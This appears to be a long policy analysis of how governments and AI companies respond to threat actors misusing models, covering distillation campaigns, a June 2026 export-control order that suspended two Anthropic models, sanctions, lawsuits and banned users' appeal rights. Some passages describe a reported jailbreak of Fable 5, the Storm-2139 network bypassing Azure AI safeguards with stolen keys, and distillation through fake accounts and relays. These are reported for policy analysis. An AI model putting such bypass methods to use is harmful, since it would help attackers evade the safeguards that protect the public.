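Regulators may want information about the company itself. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its practices and its interactions with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The commissioner's office says that OpenAI did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce documents. OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press. Until that dispute ends, outsiders have to judge OpenAI's decision not to call the police largely from the company's own account and from leaks.

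### When the user works for a government

General threat reports are more useful when the threat actor is beyond the reach of friendly police. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). Reporting that user to the local police would have achieved nothing, but the public report alerted Japan and other likely targets. The same month, OpenAI took its accusations against DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives, as Just Security notes.

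A company that operates worldwide has to choose which governments to trust, because if it helped every police force equally, it could end up giving dissidents' conversations to the officers watching them. OpenAI says it will comply only with legal process consistent with international human rights law. That leaves much of the judgement to the company, especially when a democratic government makes a questionable request.

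### What agencies know and why they struggle to share it

A company sees what a threat actor typed into its model, while an intelligence agency may have intercepted the same person's messages, seized their server or recruited a colleague. Police also hear from victims, who can confirm that an attack took place. Outside information can help a company identify an actor. Anthropic, for example, relied partly on public reporting to connect the hacking group GTG-20006 to Russian intelligence.

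Agencies often cannot explain how they know something without losing the source. A ban can also expose the source. If an AI company bans a group an hour after its members discuss a new account in a private chat, the members may realise that someone is reading the chat. An agency can leave out the source and pass on only a conclusion or an indicator, such as a network address. The company can then search its own records for the address and judge what it finds. If it finds nothing suspicious, it has to trust the agency or ignore the tip.

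Giving company staff security clearances solves only part of this problem. A cleared investigator may know why an account is dangerous but be unable to tell the uncleared manager who decides on bans, let alone the customer. Clearances can also take months and are generally limited to citizens, which makes them less useful to AI companies with many foreign employees.

The US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches also complicates information sharing. If an agency asks a company to search a customer's conversations and report back, a court may treat the company as an agent of the government and question the lack of a warrant. A general warning about a group's methods carries less of this risk because the company remains free to decide what to search.

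### The White House memo and the September advisory

The US government's most visible attempt to share what it knows with AI companies concerns distillation. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused China of systematically copying American models through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as ASIS International reported. He wrote that the government would alert AI companies to foreign threats, let them coordinate their defences and help them develop best practices, and that it would consider measures against the foreign entities involved (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*).

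The memo added little evidence that companies could use. Its estimate of the number of accounts is similar to the 24,000 that Anthropic reported in February, so the government may have been repeating what a company had told it. The promise to let companies coordinate also did not change antitrust law.

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published joint advisory AA26-251A. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the agencies called this copying the "critical core" of the companies' model development. The agencies accepted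 that distillation is a legitimate technique, but objected to the use of false accounts and relays and to the evasion of controls (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*).

Five of the six companies are among the seven that Anthropic accuses. The sixth, StepFun, is not, which suggests that the agencies drew on other companies' reports or their own intelligence. The agencies' figures are less precise than Anthropic's separate counts for each company.

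The agencies' most distinctive finding is that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. An AI company could hardly establish this from its own records. It is also one of the hardest findings for outsiders to check, since the best evidence would probably be secret. A government can also know what its companies are doing without having ordered it.

The practical advice is mainly for model providers. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises it as measures for detection, response and information sharing between organisations. Warning signs include fraudulent sign-ups, hidden locations and abnormal patterns of use. The agencies matched the methods to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and added several that it lacked. ATLAS is similar to the ATT&CK catalogue for ordinary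 hacking.

Large providers such as Anthropic were already doing much of this. The advisory probably helps smaller providers, cloud platforms and resellers more, because they see part of the traffic but may have no team investigating distillation. Because the advisory is public, the accused companies can also read it and change their methods. The most useful indicators, such as addresses in current use, are better sent privately to the companies that can act on them.

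### Early access and the vulnerability clearinghouse

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation on new models. Developers can give government testers access to a model before its release, and a clearinghouse handles information about software vulnerabilities.

Government testers can try methods they know from intelligence work without explaining where they learned them. They can then tell the developer that a safeguard fails and leave out which foreign service would exploit it. This avoids some of the problems of secrecy, but the developer still needs enough detail to fix the safeguard.

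A clearinghouse could help with the backlog of unrepaired software flaws that Project Glasswing exposed. It could combine duplicate reports and send each flaw to whoever maintains the software. But intelligence agencies use undisclosed flaws for spying, and the US government has long had an internal process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it secret. Companies will be more willing to contribute if they know the government will not keep the flaws they report secret.

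Cooperation may also be less voluntary than it looks when the government has other ways to pressure a company. Anthropic made four commitments to the US government on 30 June, less than three weeks after an export-control order forced it to suspend two models. A company in that position has a strong reason to cooperate, even though it can refuse.

### British and European arrangements

Britain also relies largely on voluntary cooperation, but it has put more of the work in public-facing bodies. The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so it can draw on secret information when it writes public advice. Its Industry 100 scheme brings in staff from private companies to work part-time alongside its own. The AI Security Institute tests leading companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. Companies know whom to contact, but these agreements do not allow Britain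 to force an American developer to share a model.

The European Union relies more on legal duties. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. But the AI Office is a regulator, and national security remains each member state's responsibility. A company that finds a foreign spy using its model against targets in five EU countries may therefore have to deal with five intelligence services, each with its own secrecy rules.

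## Government orders, export controls, sanctions and lawsuits

Governments can also order a company to cut off access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days and was aimed at foreigners, but American customers lost access too.

### How export controls work

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before an item reaches foreign countries or foreign nationals. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which items need a licence, and for which destinations and buyers. The rules cover goods such as chips, and also "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

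An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If an American chip company shows controlled designs to a Canadian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to US permanent residents, so a Canadian engineer with a green card could see the same designs without a licence.

BIS usually sets its rules in public, but it can also privately notify a company by letter that certain exports now need a licence. These "is-informed" letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered every foreign national worldwide.

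### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

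The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

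The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026)). It also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

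On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Mythos 5, the less protected model, therefore came back first, but only for approved users.

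The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added a classifier and made commitments about testing and information sharing. Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

### How serious the jailbreak was

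Lutnick's letter stated that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model, so if researchers could get past the safeguards within days, an intelligence service with more time might get further, and officials could not know in advance how far. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which gave it a reason not to exaggerate the problem.

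Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. At the company's request, the security researcher Katie Moussouris assessed Amazon's paper. She wrote that the researchers had given Fable 5 open-source code containing both publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted, then assembled the model's output by hand into scripts for testing repairs. She considered this ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass" (The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models*).

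To find out whether Fable 5 had given the researchers anything special, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models.

| Task from Amazon's report | Other models that could do it |
|---|---|
| Find the same software flaws | Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, among other weaker models |
| Write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them | All eight that Anthropic tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

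Kimi K2.7 matters most here because it is a Chinese open-weight model. A foreign intelligence service could download it and do everything in Amazon's report regardless of Commerce's order to Anthropic, so the order barely limited what the actors Lutnick named could do with this technique.

However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. They show that the jailbreak had produced little so far, but they don't rule out that it would produce more against harder targets, where Fable 5 might do much better than Kimi K2.7. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

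More than 80 security professionals signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the order, and the number later passed 100. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter, and signatories included people from Nvidia, Adobe and Google. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders. They also asked for an open, scientific process for assessing such risks.

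Two of these arguments weaken each other. If other models find flaws about as well as Fable 5, attackers gain little from it, but defenders also lose little when it is unavailable for 18 days. The letter is more persuasive about precedent. Anthropic thinks every company's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that withdrew a model whenever someone found such a jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

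On the public evidence, the order was out of proportion to the jailbreak, though the government may have had better evidence that it kept secret. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). The government has not published an evaluation that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's tests.

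Anthropic wants Congress to give the government the power to block model releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, its chief executive had proposed letting the government block models that independent assessors found unacceptably dangerous. Such a process would make decisions easier to check, but it would probably be too slow for a jailbreak that attackers were already using, so the government would still need some emergency power.

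An earlier dispute also made some people suspicious of the order. In February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled in August that this was illegal punishment for criticising the government (Huamani (2026), *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals court later sided with the Pentagon in a separate case (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither ruling concerned the export order or shows why Commerce issued it.

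### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department had never before used export controls to stop people from using an AI model. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things the department might control.

| What the government controls | Whom the control affects | How well it fits the law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly Anthropic's own foreign staff, because customers never receive the weights | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
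| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguably, if the answer is information needed to make or use a controlled hacking tool |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user, including someone asking for a recipe | Poorly, because BIS has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export |

The June order covered any use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that companies have relied on to treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The House vote suggests that BIS did not already have that power. The bill was still pending in June.

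Commerce could reply that a user who collects enough of a model's answers can copy some of its abilities, a process called distillation, so access to a model is similar to receiving it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. It compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can laboriously work out a program's design from its object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code.

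The letter cited two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for the concern about military intelligence. But the regulation applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the order applied equally to civilians in countries such as Norway.

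On 18 June, a group of House members also asked Commerce whether it had followed the steps the 2018 Act requires before controlling an emerging technology, including consultation between agencies and public notice (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed Commerce's letter and said that it did not need their review.

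A court might have settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and had some Canadian developers working in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion said it had instantly lost its main development tool, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that the order exceeded Commerce's powers under the 2018 Act and that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5 (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)).

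Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer said the case had always been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Anthropic never sued over the order, so no judge ruled on whether it was legal. A short order can do a lot of damage and still end before a court rules on it, which leaves the government free to use the same legal theory again.

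### The request to OpenAI

While the Anthropic order was in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and gave about 20 companies a preview on 26 June (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)), saying it expected a broad release within weeks.

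OpenAI wrote publicly that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff more bluntly that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" (The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*). He also said publicly that the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

The request did less damage than the order because nobody had yet built a product on GPT-5.6, but it left customers with even less to challenge. Legion could sue over a letter that Commerce had signed, whereas a company left out of OpenAI's preview could only object to OpenAI's decision.

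OpenAI also may not have been entirely free to refuse. The executive order of 2 June, which set up government previews of new models, expressly creates no licensing requirement. But according to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers stayed out of the process, and that companies now knew this. OpenAI had seen one of those tools used on its main competitor two weeks earlier.

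### Orders by nationality and orders against named actors

A government can order a company to exclude everyone of a certain nationality, or only the people and organisations that it names.

| | Order by nationality | Order against named actors |
|---|---|---|
| What enforcement requires | Proof of every user's citizenship and residence status | Evidence against each actor, and constant work to find its new accounts and companies |
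| Whom it wrongly excludes | Almost everyone it covers | People whom investigators misidentify, and innocent staff of a listed organisation |
| Whom it misses | Threat actors who are citizens or permanent residents, and foreigners with a false identity | Every actor that investigators have not yet found |

Suppose a model has 100 million users, of whom 60 million are foreign nationals. Of all the users, 1,000 are threat actors, and 900 of those are foreign. A perfectly enforced nationality order stops those 900 but excludes about 60 million innocent people, or nearly 67,000 for each threat actor stopped. An order against 300 named users, with one name in ten wrong, stops 270 threat actors and excludes 30 innocent people. It leaves 730 threat actors with access, compared with 100 under the nationality order. The nationality order is therefore defensible only when a single missed actor could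 do immense harm.

Perfect enforcement of a nationality rule is unrealistic. A network address shows roughly where someone is, but not whether a user in Seattle is American, a Canadian with a green card or a Canadian on a work visa. Customers would also have to check nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to trace every internal tool that sends requests to a restricted model, because a foreign employee's use of such a tool could count as a deemed export. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A company might have to collect such data from hundreds of millions of people to exclude a few.

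An order limited to China, Russia and similar countries would have added little, because Anthropic already refused to serve them. Users there get access through relays and false identities that make them look like customers elsewhere. This is the best argument for a worldwide order, but a threat actor who can pose as a Singaporean can probably pose as an American too. The June order kept such people out only because Anthropic shut out everyone.

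Broad orders can also push foreign customers towards models that nobody can switch off. Bracy quotes Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, who complained that a foreign government had turned off a model British hospitals were piloting. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. If those buyers choose Chinese open-weight models, American companies lose sales and American investigators can no longer monitor any threat actors among them.

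The government has options between an order by nationality and a list of names. The exemption of 26 June named the organisations that could use Mythos 5, which suits a model with a few hundred users but not one with hundreds of millions. Commerce could also publish technical criteria for the models it wants to control, as Mayer Brown suggests, so that developers know in advance which models are covered. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government lacks proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. One such remedy for a narrow jailbreak would be an order to block the technique within a few days.

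### Trade blacklists

The main US list of named companies is the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company controlled items, and for many companies BIS presumes it will refuse. BIS can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company threatens national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. That is a much lower standard than criminal courts apply.

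The Entity List has done little to stop distillation so far. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's armed forces, but according to Anthropic, Zhipu was still distilling Claude about a year and a half later. A listing hurts an AI developer mainly by making advanced chips harder to buy. It does not close fraudulent accounts, and it may not forbid an American company from serving a listed customer if using a hosted model is not an export.

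Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recommends adding DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax to the US Entity List as a first step in gradually increasing pressure. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that a panel of US agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms by June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. S&P Global reported in July that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

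In November, BIS added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. It cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not say that any had done so (Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026)). One is a subsidiary of Alibaba, and the other six are connected with Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). DeepSeek is not among the seven, and the stated reason does not concern distillation. The listing was slow. US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the chipmaker Nvidia put it on its internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before BIS listed it.

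Listed companies can also keep operating under new names. Just Security cites research showing that some Chinese technology companies set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of a listing. BIS wrote a rule that would automatically cover any company at least half owned by a listed one, but the government suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

### Sanctions

Sanctions can go further than export controls. When the US Treasury "blocks" a person or company, it freezes any property they have within US reach and forbids Americans to do business with them. This would clearly bar an American AI company from knowingly serving them, whether or not access to a model counts as an export.

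Just Security proposes a new sanctions programme for the misappropriation of AI capabilities. The president would first authorise a ban on American cloud companies supplying the listed laboratories with computing power for training. The Treasury could then block individual executives and engineers who ran distillation campaigns, along with the operators of the relays they used. If the laboratories continued, the Treasury would block them too, and the sanctions would automatically extend to companies they own.

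Relay operators are in some ways better targets for sanctions than the laboratories. Blocking one does not disrupt the many businesses that use Chinese models, and the companies that issue stablecoins can freeze a sanctioned operator's wallets. But someone first has to identify the operator, and its customers can easily find another relay. Sanctions on the larger suppliers of fraudulent accounts might do more, because many relays depend on those suppliers.

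China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Just Security considers this a greater danger than action against American AI companies, because those companies sell little in China. The US sanctions statute does not allow controls on "informational materials", which arguably include an AI model's answers, according to Harvard Law Review. A ban on supplying computing power would avoid this legal obstacle because it does not restrict access to information.

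### Rules for cloud companies, weights and chips

A threat actor who loses access to a hosted model may rent computing power and run an open-weight model instead. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make this harder to do anonymously. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, find out who really owns any that are companies, and report those that trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule.

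The proposal is aimed at companies that rent out computers on which customers run software they choose. It would not clearly cover a company like Anthropic, whose customers only send requests to a model. It would probably have the same weaknesses as other identity checks, and cloud companies in other countries could still serve anyone who failed the check. But it would leave a record for investigators, and unlike a nationality order, it would let an honest foreign customer keep the service.

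The government has also tried to control model weights directly. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but exempted weights that anyone could already download. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled innovation. In June 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown wrote that the government's policy was not to enforce the rule.

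Enforcing the rule would not have stopped the misuse described in Anthropic's threat reports, because those users reached Claude through accounts and never had its weights. A written rule would at least have told companies in advance which models it covered. The administration rejected this approach as too burdensome, then thirteen months later used a private letter to impose a much broader restriction on two models.

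Export controls still focus mainly on chips. On 16 November 2026, Commerce issued a rule restricting the sale of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requiring licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Such rules can limit the computing power a foreign laboratory has for training, but they do much less to restrict a small gang, which can run a capable open-weight model on a few rented machines.

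### Private lawsuits

A company can sue without waiting for a government to act. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people who had used stolen API keys to reach AI services on its Azure cloud platform. They had bypassed the safeguards and resold the access with instructions for producing harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139. In February 2025, it named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

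Microsoft disrupted the network without relying on arrests. A court let it seize a website central to the operation, which cut off the resellers and gave investigators new evidence. According to Microsoft, members of the network then began to blame one another, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. Microsoft also said it was preparing to refer cases to criminal authorities in the United States and abroad.

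A lawsuit like this has an advantage over an is-informed letter because a judge reviews the evidence before anyone loses a website. But the first hearing may take place without the defendants, in which case the judge hears only the company's side. Suits are also slow and expensive, and resellers can register another website. Suits work best against a network that depends on a few American services, because a US court can order those services to stop helping it.

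Suing a large distiller would be harder. Anthropic could claim breach of contract, but it would have to prove who was behind thousands of accounts opened under false names, and then enforce a judgment against a company with most of its assets in China. The US government could bring criminal charges for unauthorised access, though Just Security doubts the government could enforce them against people in China. A civil judgment might matter more to a company like Alibaba, which does business abroad and has assets that courts outside China can reach.

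## Notice, reasons and appeal for people who lose access

People who lose access can challenge the decision, but their claims depend mainly on who made it.

| Who acted | What the user can claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A company on its own | Breach of contract; in the EU, sometimes also reasons and a human review | The contract usually lets the company end access on suspicion |
| A company under pressure from the US government | Coercion that violates freedom of speech | Proving that the pressure caused the ban |
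| A government, by legal order | That the order exceeds the government's powers or denies due process | Secret evidence, and orders that end before a court rules |

### Claims against a company

The US Constitution restricts the government, so a user whom a company bans on its own initiative has to rely mostly on the contract, which favours the company. Anthropic can terminate access on suspicion of a violation alone, and software companies commonly cap their liability at about what the customer has paid. A freelancer with a $20 subscription who loses a $5,000 job because of a mistaken ban may recover little more than the subscription fee.

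According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may" give users its reasons for a decision and "may" reassess the decision when they appeal. It does commit to reversing the decision if the appeal succeeds.

European contract law can give users more grounds to challenge a restriction. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) describes a dispute over a politician's Facebook page whose reach Meta had quietly reduced. The Ghent Court of Appeal accepted Meta's terms as valid and agreed that most of the posts it examined broke them. It still ruled the restriction unlawful, partly because the politician had no way to contest it, which breached Meta's duty to perform the contract in good faith. Meta had to pay damages, including the cost of advertisements he had bought to reach his own followers. The court added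 that its ruling does not automatically apply to other cases.

### How far the Digital Services Act reaches

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users stronger rights, but it does not fit chatbots well. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a hosting service that suspends an account because of information the user provided must give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. It must cover the facts and the rule behind the decision, any use of automation, and how to challenge it.

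Online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public, have further duties. They must let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and qualified staff must supervise the answers. Users can also go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, but it does not have to follow the decision.

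Legal scholars disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that it is not, because the model produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, reply that ChatGPT also stores prompts, which users provide. They accept that private prompts do not reach the public, so ordinary conversations do not make ChatGPT an online platform. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish, usually meet the definition. On this reading, OpenAI must give reasons to someone it bans over private conversations, but must offer a complaints process only to someone it bans over a published GPT.

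On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, a first for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The classification gives banned users little, because the Act's complaint rules belong to its part on online platforms. The new duties, which start in January 2027, are risk assessments, mitigation, audits, data access for researchers and transparency reports (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

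OpenAI and Anthropic describe their coverage under the EU Digital Services Act differently. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* includes ChatGPT as a whole and mentions internal complaints, while Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act.

Some excluded people probably have no right to reasons on any reading, because the decision to exclude them is not an objection to information they provided. Examples are a German engineer whom Anthropic excludes because a Chinese company owns her employer, and a security researcher whose application for verified access fails. RUSI notes that even some researchers who are given access do not understand what kind of access they have.

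### Automated bans and the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person (Covington, 2025). A company may still automate a decision necessary for a contract, but the person must be able to give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

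A ban is solely automated if software both flags the account and closes it. *Does article 22 apply to our use of profiling tools?*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a system that classifies an account as a bot and disables it. A ban falls outside Article 22 if a person meaningfully weighs the evidence first, but clicking "approve" on whatever the software recommends would not be enough.

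It is harder to say whether losing a chatbot is a significant effect. The Ghent court decided that reducing a politician's reach affected him significantly but deleting his posts did not. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without meaningful human involvement between 2018 and 2022, according to VinciWorks' *A computer cut off their income*. Uber is appealing. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes how drivers had also sued over deactivations, arguing that they had lost a vital source of income. A translator who depends on Claude for her work could make a similar argument, but a hobbyist who can switch to Gemini would have a weaker case.

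The rule may also apply to shared warnings. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. If AI companies banned nearly everyone on a shared list, a court might also treat an automated listing as an automated decision.

These rights belong to people, so a company that loses its account cannot use them. They have also become less certain. Britain relaxed its version in February 2026, though people there can still ask for human intervention. The European Commission proposed weakening Article 22, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states' draft compromise dropped that change. The wider GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in July, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

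### When the government pressed the company

The First Amendment forbids US officials from coercing a private company into suppressing someone's speech. In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressured insurers to drop it because of its gun-rights advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed in May 2024. Courts ask whether the official's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as threatening government action in order to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's wording and tone, their power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

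Some of this fits the pressure on AI companies in 2026. A plaintiff could point to the head of BIS telling Congress that his agency had "tools" to use on developers that stayed out of the preview process. But the plaintiff would also have to show that officials were targeting speech. That would be much easier for a campaign group banned for the leaflets it writes than for someone banned for using a model to break into hospitals, which is conduct.

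*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, shows how hard it is to prove that an official caused a ban. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future pressure, they had to show that a particular official was likely to cause a particular platform to restrict them again soon. They could not, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun doing so before many of the contacts with officials.

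A banned AI user may know even less. If the FBI sends Anthropic a network address and Anthropic then finds a violation in its records, the user sees only a notice about breaking the rules, and Anthropic can truthfully say that it made the decision itself. A user who seeks damages for a past ban does not have to show that another is likely, but officials may have immunity. An appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo had immunity because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

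A written order, like the one to Anthropic in June 2026, makes causation easy to prove. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Foreigners abroad generally cannot rely on constitutional rights. Ending an order does not necessarily end a lawsuit over it. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his case after the government took him off the no-fly list, because the government had not shown that it would keep him off.

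### How many people appeal and win

The most useful figures come from Anthropic, which reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier numbers come from its February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 updates.

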